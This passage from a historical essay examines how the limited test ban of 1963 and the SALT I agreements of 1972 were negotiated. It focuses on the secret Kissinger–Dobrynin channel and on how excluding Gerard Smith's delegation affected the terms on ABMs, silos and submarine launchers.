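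On 19 December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes. In his reply of 28 December, which the White House published as his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy welcomed the principle but referred to "some misunderstanding" over the number. Kennedy wrote that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that he himself had hoped Moscow would match this reduction with a move of its own. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspections unnecessary and had agreed to them solely for the sake of a treaty, so he regarded the offer itself as the Soviet concession.

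Foster met Soviet representatives in New York in January with authority to settle at five inspections. They would discuss only two or three, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). By March the American figure was seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. That month Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection and that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies.

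The secret American minimum and the Soviet offer were therefore only two inspections a year apart. The misunderstanding did not create that difference, since three was an old Soviet figure and Khrushchev had other reasons to resist. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Even if the two governments had agreed on a number, they would have had to settle how inspectors worked, and Kennedy would have had to get the result past the Joint Chiefs and the Senate. But the private remarks made it much harder for Khrushchev to raise his offer. Zhukov told Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" and that Khrushchev had to show results for his policy of seeking agreements. If Khrushchev believed that he had already met the American demand, going up to five would have meant making a second concession.

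### Cousins, Harriman and the limited treaty

Cousins first went to Moscow in December 1962 on a private mission for the Vatican. He returned in April 1963 to help break the deadlock, according to the historian Peter Kuznick's *Peace For All Time*. Kennedy was also writing to Khrushchev privately. He called the dispute "an honest misunderstanding" in a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, delivered on 11 April, and suggested sending a senior envoy for informal talks. Foster had said something similar at Geneva in March, but added that Kennedy's December letter left no room for doubt. Kennedy more generously accepted that Khrushchev's representatives sincerely believed an American had offered three inspections, though he did not concede that any had.

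On 30 April, Khrushchev agreed to receive an envoy. After further letters, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev agreed to hold high-level talks on the test ban in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington that drew some of its language from Cousins. He called for a new attitude to the Cold War and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called the speech the best by a president since Roosevelt. Because the leaders had already agreed on the talks, the speech probably did more to improve the atmosphere for them than to bring them about, though many accounts treat it as the turning point.

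The Cuban crisis also led to a direct link between Washington and Moscow that needed no secret messenger. During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate. American and Soviet delegates at Geneva signed an agreement for the link on 20 June 1963, and it opened at the end of August. The hotline, as it became known, was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so that each leader would have a written text. It was meant for emergencies, not for bypassing negotiators.

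Khrushchev made the decisive move on the test ban in public, in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. He proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be monitored from a distance without inspections. The West had proposed similar bans several times, most recently in August 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected them. His quarrel with China may explain the change better than any message from Kennedy. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy during the test-ban talks, and the American envoy, W. Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate Beijing.

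Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, had met Khrushchev before. Kennedy and his advisers approved his written instructions on 9 July, which according to Burr and Montford gave him wide discretion. He was to try first for a comprehensive ban and could settle for the limited one if that proved impossible. He and Lord Hailsham, the British envoy, began talks on 15 July. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the envoys supported this only in words. The negotiators agreed on a text by late July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

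Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier to ratify. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that American superiority depended on testing in all environments. They now accepted the treaty on condition that the White House continued testing underground and improved its monitoring of Soviet tests. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, above the two thirds required. The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout, but underground tests became routine. France and China did not join the treaty and later tested above ground, China from October 1964.

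## The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel, 1969 to 1971

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union had begun deploying ABMs around Moscow the year before, and Johnson wanted both countries to limit them. Russian Life (2007) recounts that Kosygin had already indicated he was willing to begin talks. But at Glassboro he would not set a date, and he defended ABMs as weapons that save lives. That September the United States announced a missile defence of its own. In July 1968 Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to talk, and he planned to open the talks at a summit in the Soviet Union. He cancelled the trip when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August.

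By November 1969, when SALT finally opened, Richard Nixon was president. He already had a private line to the Soviet leadership.

### Who knew about the channel

Nixon asked for the channel at his first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969, and the Politburo agreed. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ran it and later described how it worked (*Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*). He and Dobrynin usually met in the Map Room, on the ground floor of the White House residence. For nearly two years they mainly discussed crises and exchanged general views. They began negotiating in detail in January 1971.

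Secretary of State William Rogers knew that Kissinger and Dobrynin met, but not what they were negotiating. In June 1969 Kissinger sent him a less complete record of one conversation than the one Nixon received, according to the Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*. Kissinger also excluded some of his own staff. In April 1970 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist on his staff, threatened to leave because Kissinger had kept him out of the substance of SALT. Sonnenfeldt's letter appears in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

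More people knew about the channel on the Soviet side than on the American side. Burr (2007) notes in *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador* that Dobrynin reported to the Foreign Ministry, whose experts knew of the talks and could advise him. In February 1972, when Dobrynin was about to see Secretary of State Rogers, Kissinger briefed him on what Rogers did and did not know. Dobrynin told Moscow that this was a "unique situation".

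Neither man brought a note-taker. Dobrynin's accounts are usually fuller because reporting to Moscow was a large part of his job, whereas Kissinger saw Nixon almost every weekday and could brief him in person. Kissinger took sixteen days to send Nixon his record of a crucial meeting on 9 January 1971. Both men later maintained that the lack of an official record had caused no trouble in the negotiations, but the record of the January meeting gives reason to doubt them.

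### What each side wanted

The Soviet position had changed since Glassboro. Moscow now wanted a treaty on ABMs alone, leaving offensive weapons for later, and formally proposed this in December 1970. If the talks did cover offensive weapons, it wanted to count American aircraft that could reach Soviet territory from Europe or from carriers. Washington refused to count these forward-based aircraft, which it considered part of the defence of its allies. It also refused to limit ABMs without limiting offensive missiles. The Soviet Union was rapidly building ICBMs, including very large ones that might threaten American missiles in their silos. The United States had stopped adding missiles and was fitting more warheads to those it had.

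Nixon and Kissinger thought that Safeguard, an American ABM programme designed for up to twelve sites, gave them something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. A treaty on ABMs alone would have used up that leverage. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, explains that other officials favoured starting with ABMs because limits on defences would themselves ease the pressure to build missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger himself used this argument with members of Congress in June 1972.

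Nixon's bargaining position was also weakening because many in Congress did not want to pay for Safeguard. In March 1971, a *New York Times* editorial called the proposed limits on offensive missiles "valueless" unless Nixon was also prepared to ban multiple warheads. A note in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* quotes the editorial.

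### From Kissinger's offer to the announcement

In early January 1971, while working in California, Kissinger decided to move both SALT and the Berlin negotiations into the private channel. His aide William Hyland recalled the plan in a memoir quoted in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. On 9 January Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy for a meeting of just under two hours, which also covered Berlin, the Middle East, Vietnam and the harassment of Soviet diplomats in New York.

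Kissinger offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement if the two governments kept working on offensive limits and neither started building new land-based missiles in the meantime. This was a concession, since Washington had initially preferred a single comprehensive agreement. Kissinger added that submarines might need some special provision. When Dobrynin asked what he meant, Kissinger said he had no specific proposal and had mentioned submarines only in case Washington raised them later. Kissinger and Dobrynin would settle the basic issues in February, their leaders would exchange letters or public statements, and the delegations would work out the details in Vienna.

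The State Department has published two versions of Kissinger's record of this offer, which differ on how long the freeze would last. In the full memorandum, it covers "the period of these negotiations". In an extract that Kissinger's staff prepared, it continues "until there was a formal agreement" on offensive weapons. If the talks had broken down, the freeze would have ended under the first wording but not the second. In Dobrynin's account, but not in Kissinger's, Kissinger told him that the election would take up 1972, so only 1971 realistically remained for major agreements. Dobrynin could therefore tell Moscow that Nixon was in a hurry.

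On 23 January Dobrynin said that Moscow would quite possibly accept. He suggested that the delegations in Vienna might meanwhile conclude an agreement on accidental war "in order to show some progress". In February he confirmed that the Politburo accepted the link in principle, though it still preferred a treaty on ABMs alone.

Getting this into writing took three more months. An American draft of 17 February contained specific dates and confined ABMs to the defence of the two capitals. Dobrynin's one-page reply of 15 March mentioned neither the capitals nor a freeze, as Kissinger told Nixon in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Formal talks resumed in Vienna the same day. In a later note Moscow accepted a freeze in principle, but said the two sides would discuss details only after they had agreed on ABMs. Kissinger wrote an alternative in the margin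 under which they would settle both issues at the same time.

Yet when they spoke by telephone after the note arrived, Kissinger himself told Dobrynin that the delegations should first settle which ABM sites to allow. The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation* also shows why he wanted an exchange of letters. "Nobody knows about this position yet," he said, referring to his own government. He could not send new instructions to Vienna without explaining where they came from, so he needed a formal event to "trigger" them.

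In late April, after a Communist Party congress that had occupied the Soviet leadership, Moscow accepted the basic terms. Kissinger and Dobrynin then spent much of May on the wording. Kissinger wanted the letter to say that the two sides would have "worked on" the freeze, rather than "discussed" it, before completing the ABM agreement. Dobrynin replied that consulting Moscow again would take another two weeks, and offered an oral assurance that the two agreements would be concluded together. Nixon wanted something more formal but took Kissinger's advice to go ahead. The American secretaries of state and defense had not yet seen any of the text. Dobrynin remarked that the whole Soviet government had gone over each sentence, for the first time in his nine years of work.

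Nixon read the joint statement on television at noon on 20 May. Under it, the two governments would "concentrate this year" on an ABM agreement and, together with concluding it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Moscow had given up its demand for a treaty on ABMs alone and had in effect put off the question of forward-based aircraft. Nixon had settled for a partial and temporary limit on missiles. The statement left out submarines, the number of ABM sites and the dates of the freeze.

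### Semenov's proposal to Smith

The two sets of talks had collided two weeks earlier. At a dinner on 4 May, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister leading the Soviet delegation in Vienna, read from a written brief and suggested to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, that they combine an ABM agreement with restraint on ICBMs. Two days later, two junior Soviet delegates took aside Raymond Garthoff, one of Smith's senior colleagues, and urged the Americans to respond favourably. On 9 May, Semenov discussed the idea in detail with Smith for five hours on a boat trip. Smith reported it as a new Soviet proposal, unaware that President Nixon had offered much the same thing in January.

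Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the morning of 11 May. According to the State Department transcript, he said Nixon would suspect either confusion in Moscow or a deliberate attempt to turn his officials against him. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make such a proposal, and he had a telegram in which Semenov denied having made one. He added that everyone in his government knew Semenov could talk for five hours about anything, and he described the episode as "just a delegation fishing".

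Smith expected instructions for a reply. Even if Dobrynin was right that Semenov's ideas were not the Soviet position, Kissinger could not tell Smith so, "because no one knows I have talked with you". He warned Dobrynin that unless they sorted it out, Washington would have to give a formal answer in Vienna and there would be "total confusion".

Alexander Haig, Nixon's deputy national security adviser, gave a political explanation, telling the president that "they" wanted to deny him the credit and did not want him re-elected. It is more likely that the Soviet delegation was testing whether Smith would accept better terms, though how much it knew is unclear. *Gerard C. Smith*, an essay by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, says that the Kremlin told Semenov about the private talks and that he then sought a better deal from Smith. Dobrynin said the delegation knew nothing of the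 talks, but Semenov's written brief suggests that he had at least some new instructions. Kissinger had already been annoyed to find, in December 1970, that Semenov had told Smith about secret discussions of a summit.

It is also unclear whether Semenov's terms were worse for the United States. Garrity and Mahan write that Kissinger feared the Soviets were using the Vienna talks to undo the link between ABMs and missiles. Yet he told Dobrynin that Semenov's proposal was "identical to what you and I discussed". He may have exaggerated the likeness to pressure Dobrynin. Smith had heard Semenov's proposal firsthand but could not compare it with what Kissinger and Dobrynin had discussed.

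*Détente or Razryadka* (Stackhouse, 2013), a dissertation on Kissinger and Dobrynin's telephone calls, credits progress in these years largely to the empathy and trust between them. The call of 11 May partly supports this view, because Dobrynin consulted Moscow's telegrams while they talked and Kissinger accepted that Dobrynin was acting in good faith. But they were clearing up confusion that their own secrecy had created.

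### The costs of leaving out the delegation

Kissinger told Smith about the channel over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Smith's own record is among the State Department documents. He saw at once that the drafting was imprecise and that critics would mock two governments for agreeing to agree. He also thought the statement weakened the American position by taking an ABM agreement for granted. Kissinger said he had no flexibility to make further changes. Smith called the result good but said he could take no responsibility for the drafting.

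The imprecision caused trouble within days. Moscow's Russian text used the word "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Kissinger had to get Dobrynin to authenticate the English version. In Vienna, the Soviet delegation then said that the two sides would discuss the freeze only after fully negotiating the ABM agreement, and would conclude both together. Kissinger saw this as a ploy to separate the two, but the published text permitted this order. It was also close to what he had said on the telephone in the spring, and he had only an oral assurance to the contrary. He pressed Dobrynin again and told the American negotiator in the Berlin talks to slow them down.

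The question of submarine-launched missiles took much longer to settle. Burr writes that Kissinger initially committed to leaving them out of the freeze. The American record of 9 January contains no such commitment, but no demand to include them either. As late as April 1972 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would find it very difficult to include submarines, and the two governments settled the matter only around the Moscow summit that May. Garthoff later argued that Kissinger, bargaining without specialists, had let these missiles slip out of the freeze, so that Washington had to bargain to get them back in. Dobrynin had already reported in February 1971 that Kissinger was nervous about discussing details, in case he was "caught flat-footed" without professional expertise.

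In his memoir, *Doubletalk*, Smith complained of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation" by Nixon and Kissinger. His objection was practical as well as personal. A negotiator who does not know his president's latest offer may argue against it, or fail to recognise a Soviet retreat from it. The other side may know more about American policy than he does. Soviet leaders could compare what Kissinger told Dobrynin with what Smith told Semenov, and pursue whichever was more favourable. In Washington only Nixon, Kissinger and a few aides could do the same, and they could not discuss it with the delegation.

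Trust did not recover after the announcement. In October 1971 Smith learned from a news ticker that Nixon might negotiate SALT in Moscow. "I look like a fool with Semenov," he told Kissinger. Rogers complained to H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, that he did not need to be involved but had to be informed. Nixon claimed that he had consulted Rogers, but based this on a February meeting where Nixon had spoken vaguely of "writing a letter or something".

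Kissinger himself identified another drawback of the channel. While the departments did not know about it, he wrote, they had a reason to move towards feasible positions, because none wanted to be blamed for failure. Once they knew he would step in to break deadlocks, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. If he was right, each successful use of the channel made the official process less likely to settle the next dispute by itself.

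### What Smith could have obtained alone

Kissinger denied that he had negotiated without expert support. He estimated that the official machinery handled at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations. Nixon used the channel when the two governments were deadlocked, or when American agencies or members of the delegation could not agree among themselves. Even then, he chose from options the departments had prepared. Kissinger conceded that the "procedural and human cost was high" and said the arrangement was not a precedent. The historian Richard Moss has defended the channel, arguing that the official process was prone to leaks and indecision.

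Leaks were a real danger, as the press had already reported the main disagreements over SALT. If Nixon's willingness to trade away much of Safeguard had become known in January, Congress might have cut the programme before Moscow gave anything in return. But the risk of leaks does not explain why Smith heard nothing until the day before the announcement, several weeks after Moscow had accepted the basic terms. The tapes point to another motive. Nixon was afraid that Rogers and Smith would get the credit, and he was angry when a television correspondent gave it to Smith and Semenov anyway.

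The claim that the machinery could not decide is weaker. At their breakfast Kissinger told Smith that he had wanted to put this approach into the delegation's guidance, but that this had not worked out and only secrecy could produce the result. Yet Kissinger chaired the committees that prepared the options, and Nixon had the authority to overrule any department, as he had done over biological weapons. Using the channel avoided having the argument first, though that argument might have been mild. When Kissinger told Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Moorer was enthusiastic that Nixon had held out against a treaty on ABMs alone. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, warned that Congress would now be harder to persuade on weapons spending, but he did not try to stop the announcement. Both men were responding to a decision already made, however, and might have fought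 harder in January.

Smith's existing instructions would not have allowed him to make the January offer. According to Tal's *SALT Begins*, he even had to clear his statements with Washington in the first round. He had asked for more flexibility in May 1970. The formal Soviet proposal that December was still for ABMs alone. Semenov's approach in May 1971 came after the Politburo had accepted the link through Dobrynin, so it doesn't show that the delegations were about to solve the problem themselves.

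If Nixon had authorised Smith to make the same offer, Smith could probably have obtained much the same agreement. Krepon describes him as consistent in wanting to limit both ABMs and offensive missiles. His specialists would presumably have pressed the question of submarines when Dobrynin first raised it. Smith could not have traded on Berlin or a summit, which were also on Kissinger's agenda with Dobrynin, but Nixon could have used that leverage himself in a letter to Kosygin that Smith was allowed to read. The Politburo might have taken an offer made in Vienna less seriously, or answered it more slowly, but it is hard to see why the offer had to be kept from Nixon's own chief negotiator.

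## The Moscow summit of May 1972

Kissinger and Dobrynin spent the winter before the summit on the issues their May 1971 statement had left open: ABM sites, the length of the missile freeze, and submarines. Washington wanted a five-year freeze, and Moscow raised its offer from eighteen months to three years. On submarines, Kissinger first suggested 41 for each side, the number the United States already had. In mid-March he said the Soviet total might rise to the mid-fifties if Moscow retired old land-based missiles.

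Dobrynin could not see why Washington wanted such an unequal deal. "There must be some angle," he said, according to State Department historians. Kissinger replied that there was none, only serious concern about submarines. Defense Secretary Laird had endorsed trading land-based missiles for submarine missiles, but the historians found no evidence that any department knew at this stage that Kissinger was offering unequal numbers.

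### Kissinger's secret trip in April

Kissinger had visited Beijing secretly before Nixon's summit there, and Moscow wanted the same treatment. Nixon agreed in April 1972, mainly so that Kissinger could discuss Vietnam, where the North had begun a major offensive on 30 March. Kissinger was in Moscow from 20 to 24 April. Nixon sent him several messages saying he should discuss nothing else if the Vietnam talks went badly. The talks did go badly, but Kissinger still went on to discuss SALT.

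Brezhnev accepted a five-year freeze and proposed limiting the Soviet Union to 950 submarine missile launchers on 62 submarines and the United States to 656 on 41. The figure of 62 submarines had come from Kissinger, as he reminded Soviet negotiators a month later in a meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern missile submarines. Kissinger had calculated that replacing older submarines would bring the total to 48, and that trading in two old types of ICBM would bring it to 62. He had given Dobrynin these figures and assumed that Brezhnev was using them too.

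Brezhnev and Kissinger did not agree on a baseline, the number of launchers a country could have before it had to retire an old missile for each new one. The higher the Soviet baseline, the more submarines Moscow could add without retiring old missiles.

Nixon was angry at Kissinger's disobedience but accepted the results. Kissinger argued that the Soviet navy would keep a far smaller share of its submarines on duty, so the unequal numbers mattered less than they seemed. Admiral Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed after the Navy got a faster programme for its new Trident submarine. Rogers thought the inequality would look bad, especially as the Soviet Union would also have more ICBMs. Smith wanted better terms from the Soviets, and thought that if this failed the United States might do better to leave submarines out. He asked that the American reply leave room to bargain. By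 his account, Nixon answered "Bullshit." The reply, which Dobrynin received on 1 May, raised no objection to the Soviet ceilings. Washington had thus accepted, three weeks before the summit began, the numbers that critics would attack most.

### Why Moscow did not cancel

On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States would mine Haiphong harbour, a main entry point for North Vietnam's supplies, and resume bombing Hanoi and Haiphong. Kissinger had expected heavier bombing to make Moscow call off the summit, and had suggested that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. Nixon was inclined to agree until John Connally, the treasury secretary, argued that whoever cancelled would take the blame. On 11 May Nixon mentioned the summit to the visiting Soviet trade minister, whose reply indicated it was still on.

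American bombers had already hit four Soviet merchant ships by accident during air strikes in April, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018), but Brezhnev still received Kissinger days later. According to the State Department transcript, he told Kissinger that he did not want to cause a quarrel, which they could easily have had "by staying in Washington and Moscow".

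Arkady Shevchenko, who helped the Soviet Foreign Ministry prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that Soviet leaders were too committed by May to seriously consider cancelling. They were worried about Nixon's opening to China. Younger military leaders also thought that SALT would hold down spending while the Soviet Union caught up in technology. Brezhnev also wanted trade and a declaration of "Basic Principles", drafted with Kissinger in April, which implied that the two countries were equals.

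Brezhnev told Nixon that going ahead with the summit had not been easy. During it, he drove Nixon to his country house, where he and his senior colleagues Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny took turns denouncing the Vietnam War until almost eleven at night. Kissinger thought they were producing a transcript to send to Hanoi. The SALT talks went on, and if Kissinger was right, a show of anger was enough to protect Moscow's standing with its ally.

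### Negotiating in two cities

When Nixon left Washington on 20 May, the ABM Treaty was nearly finished, but the Interim Agreement, which would freeze offensive missiles, was not. By then Kissinger and Dobrynin were also using their private channel to manage the formal talks. On 17 May Dobrynin gave Kissinger the text of Moscow's latest instructions to the Soviet delegation, and Kissinger forwarded it to Smith in Helsinki (Kissinger 1972). Two days later, Moscow complained through the channel that the American delegation was too slow. Kissinger told Smith that Nixon wanted a final agreement by 24 May (Kissinger 1972).

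In Moscow, Kissinger did most of the detailed bargaining with Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy premier who knew the technical issues. Rogers and specialists from other agencies stayed in a hotel near the Kremlin and worked mainly on Europe and trade. Nixon had not told Rogers about the "Basic Principles", so Brezhnev introduced the subject at a plenary session as if it were new. "I was just 'initiating' something," he told Nixon that evening, according to the State Department record.

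Smith had to advise on talks he could not follow. Kissinger cabled him that "we never know from hour to hour with whom we are meeting". In his memoirs Kissinger conceded that both delegations should have come to Moscow. He doubted that Nixon would have agreed, but admitted he never suggested it, partly out of vanity and a wish to control the final negotiation.

### Silos and the undefined "heavy" missile

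The delegations had already agreed that neither side would convert silos for "light" ICBMs into silos for "heavy" ones. But the Soviet delegation would not define "heavy", so Moscow might still build much larger missiles and call them light. The delegations had also agreed that silos would not grow "significantly", but they had not specified how much growth was significant.

On 23 May Brezhnev astonished Kissinger by implying that he would accept a ban on any increase in the size of silos or missiles. The United States had once asked for something similar, but Kissinger now advised Nixon against it because it might stop the programme to put MIRVs on American Minuteman missiles. Nixon instead proposed letting both silos and missiles grow by up to about 15 per cent. Brezhnev seemed willing, but wanted to consult his colleagues on the figure.

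In Helsinki, Smith's military adviser saw at once that this formula would also halt the new Minuteman. Nixon and Kissinger had nearly agreed to a partial ban on MIRVs by accident. Smith suggested measuring the 15 per cent from the largest light missile on either side, the Soviet SS-11, which left ample room for the Minuteman. His suggestion became moot when Gromyko withdrew Brezhnev's offer on missile size at a session that began at 1:15 in the morning, after the Politburo had met. Kissinger later wrote that heads of government "should not negotiate complex subjects".

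The agreement never defined a heavy missile. The United States published its own definition in a unilateral statement, which did not bind Moscow. Brezhnev had objected to such statements on 23 May, asking what kind of agreement needed them. State Department historians saw no net loss, because nobody had expected a definition before the summit. But the State Department record of that evening shows that Nixon also dropped a request about mobile missiles, on the grounds that the two leaders had dealt with missile size. That reason no longer held once Gromyko withdrew the offer on missile size. It is unclear whether Nixon could have obtained anything on mobile missiles.

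The two sides still had to agree on how much silos could be enlarged. On 25 May Kissinger accepted a Soviet text saying that silos "will not be increased", but Gromyko then offered to change this to "not be substantially increased", which he called a concession. Kissinger objected that this went back on an agreed position. When Kissinger asked for a limit of 10 to 15 per cent, Smirnov asked what would happen at 15½. The Soviets accepted the limit the next day. Another State Department record shows that Gromyko later told Kissinger he could give Congress the figure.

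But the limit applied to a silo's dimensions, not its volume. If a silo becomes 15 per cent wider and no deeper, its volume grows by about 32 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32). State Department historians write that Kissinger did not realise this. He did know that Moscow was planning a new missile, the SS-19, which would have broken a 15 per cent limit on missile volume but would fit in a silo 15 per cent larger.

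### The submarine baseline

Smirnov wanted a Soviet baseline of 768 launchers, or 48 modern submarines with 16 each. Kissinger proposed 740. According to Smith's *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had between 608 and 652 launchers on modern submarines. Another 30 were on older H-class nuclear submarines, and 60 or 70 were on G-class diesel submarines. Together these came to about 740. If the baseline counted them all, every additional launcher would have to replace an older missile. Smirnov accepted 740 but wanted to count only launchers on modern submarines.

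On the afternoon of 25 May, Kissinger tried to use opposition in Washington as leverage. He read Gromyko and Smirnov a cable reporting that senior defence and intelligence officials wanted the limit of 950 to cover missiles on every type of submarine, and would rather delay the agreement if it did not. Kissinger said the Senate would not approve a treaty that these officials opposed. Smirnov answered that he faced even more criticism from the Soviet military.

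Just after half past six, Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet draft referred to 740 launchers on "nuclear" submarines, which strictly speaking included the H-class. Smirnov agreed and said this had always been the Soviet position. In his memoirs, Kissinger instead writes that Smirnov volunteered the point after asking what "H-class" meant. The negotiators then broke off so Kissinger could go with Nixon to see *Swan Lake*.

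The two sides still disagreed about the diesel submarines when they met again at 11:30 that night. Kissinger offered to leave them out of the count unless Moscow put modern missiles on them. At about the same time, Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, suggested a similar compromise but warned that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to give categorical advice. He then changed his mind, worrying that the compromise would look like a "free ride" for the Soviets. Kissinger replied sharply that the diesel submarines carried sixty short-range missiles, less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force, and had to surface to fire them. Moscow would have to give up 240 older launchers to reach its ceiling.

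Kissinger was right that the old missiles had little military value, but Smith had a point about the arithmetic. Kissinger had left the diesel submarines out of the count without lowering the baseline. The CIA estimated that modern and H-class submarines carried between 638 and 682 launchers, so Moscow could add roughly 60 to 100 more before it had to retire anything.

By then the numbers had leaked. Haig, Kissinger's deputy, reported that Senators Barry Goldwater and Henry Jackson were alarmed and that the Joint Chiefs might withdraw their support. Nixon later recalled saying "The hell with the political consequences". On 26 May the Soviet leaders accepted Kissinger's terms on silos and diesel submarines but insisted on signing that evening. The two delegations finished drafting on their way to Moscow. The texts Nixon and Brezhnev signed contained errors, so they signed corrected ones privately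 the next day.

### The terms

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM baseline | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM ceiling | 710 on 44 submarines | 950 on 62 modern submarines |

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend its capital and one missile field, and it had no time limit. The Interim Agreement was to last five years and did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. The ICBM totals are American counts because the agreement gives none and only bars new silos. Either government could withdraw on six months' notice if it believed its supreme interests were in danger, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*.

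### Jackson's amendment and the arms control agency

In August the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. When the Interim Agreement went before Congress, Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to its unequal limits. He and 42 co-sponsors introduced an amendment asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. He voted for both agreements.

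Nixon had foreseen this objection. On 23 May Brezhnev had suggested making the submarine figures permanent, or at least extending the freeze to ten years. Nixon refused to make them permanent, telling him, "People can count." The five-year limit made the inequality easier to defend, but Jackson's amendment left the next American negotiators much less free to accept unequal limits.

State Department historians thought that changes at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency were another of Jackson's conditions. Most of the agency's leading figures, and most of those on the SALT delegation, resigned or moved to other posts in the following months. Smith later wrote that someone had to take the blame for the agreements, and that it could only be the White House or the agency. If the changes were a punishment, they fell partly on people whom Nixon had kept out of the final bargaining.

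### The dispute over undisclosed documents

In June 1974 a newspaper revealed two documents that the White House had kept secret. One was a letter of 28 May 1972 in which Nixon told Brezhnev that he had no plans to replace old Titan ICBMs with new submarine missiles. In practice, this held the United States to 41 submarines rather than the 44 in the published agreement. Brezhnev had asked for a "private assurance" on the three submarines when they met on 23 May. He also said that Nixon would "have a good statement to make", presumably because the published number would be higher.

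The other document concerned the diesel submarines. In June 1972 Dobrynin gave Kissinger an interpretation that would have included them in the baseline after all. Moscow had apparently decided it would rather keep sixty old ICBMs than add sixty modern submarine missiles. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on the original terms, and Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a paper confirming them in July. By an oversight, its wording would have let Moscow put an entirely new type of missile on the diesel submarines without counting it, but Moscow never did. The White House did not show the paper to its SALT delegation, whose members might have caught the mistake. After the summit, though, Kissinger had promised Dobrynin copies of the clarifying statements on submarine missiles he was preparing for Congress, according to the State Department.

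Jackson argued that Kissinger had secretly given Moscow an advantage of 124 missiles. He counted 54 American launchers that Nixon had agreed not to build and as many as 70 launchers on Soviet diesel submarines. The total exaggerates the loss, because the Navy had no plans for the extra American submarines and most of the Soviet missiles were obsolete. Kissinger's testimony in 1974 satisfied most of his critics. But in June 1972 he had told a congressional hearing that there were "no secret understandings" on arms control. That statement is hard to defend, even if Nixon's letter only described his plans, because Brezhnev had sought the assurance as part of the bargain. The historians concluded that the way the negotiations were conducted did more harm to arms control than their content.

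### Haste and the unequal numbers

State Department historians called the summit a "substantial achievement marred by considerable confusion". Most of the faults that haste helped cause were technical. Smith's adviser caught the accidental limit on MIRVs, and the leaders corrected the errors in the signed texts. The silo formula was more serious. The historians blamed it on Kissinger's limited knowledge of the subject rather than on the summit, but the summit also contributed, because Kissinger was negotiating through the night while the specialists who could have done the calculation were in Helsinki.

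Almost any American negotiator would have had to accept unequal numbers of ICBMs. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared around the time of the summit, compared the agreement with having none. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, could not have new submarines before 1978, and had little besides its ABM programme to offer in exchange for Soviet cuts. It also led in areas the freeze did not cover. MIRVs would roughly double the warheads on its Minuteman missiles, to about 2,100, and it had some 450 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 190. Kissinger's office wrote the notes to defend the agreement, but Smith and Rogers accepted the main point. They knew of the American lead elsewhere and worried mainly about how the submarine numbers would look.

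The submarine ceiling was less clearly unavoidable. Kissinger's office predicted that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, but many analysts later thought such projections too high. Brezhnev told Nixon that even 950 launchers might be beyond his country's economic capacity under its current five-year plan, though he had reason to play down the threat. But by Kissinger's account, the Soviet Union eventually built 920 modern submarine missiles and kept the 30 on its H-class submarines, which used up the whole allowance, so the ceiling may well have restrained it.

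Even so, a lower ceiling or baseline might have been possible. Kissinger had offered in March to let the Soviet Union have more submarines than the United States, and Nixon accepted the figure of 62 before the summit, so haste at the summit cannot explain either decision. When Smith asked for room to bargain, three weeks remained to test the Soviet position. If Shevchenko was right about how much Moscow wanted the summit, asking for better terms would have carried little risk.

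## Vladivostok in 1974 and the loss of SALT II

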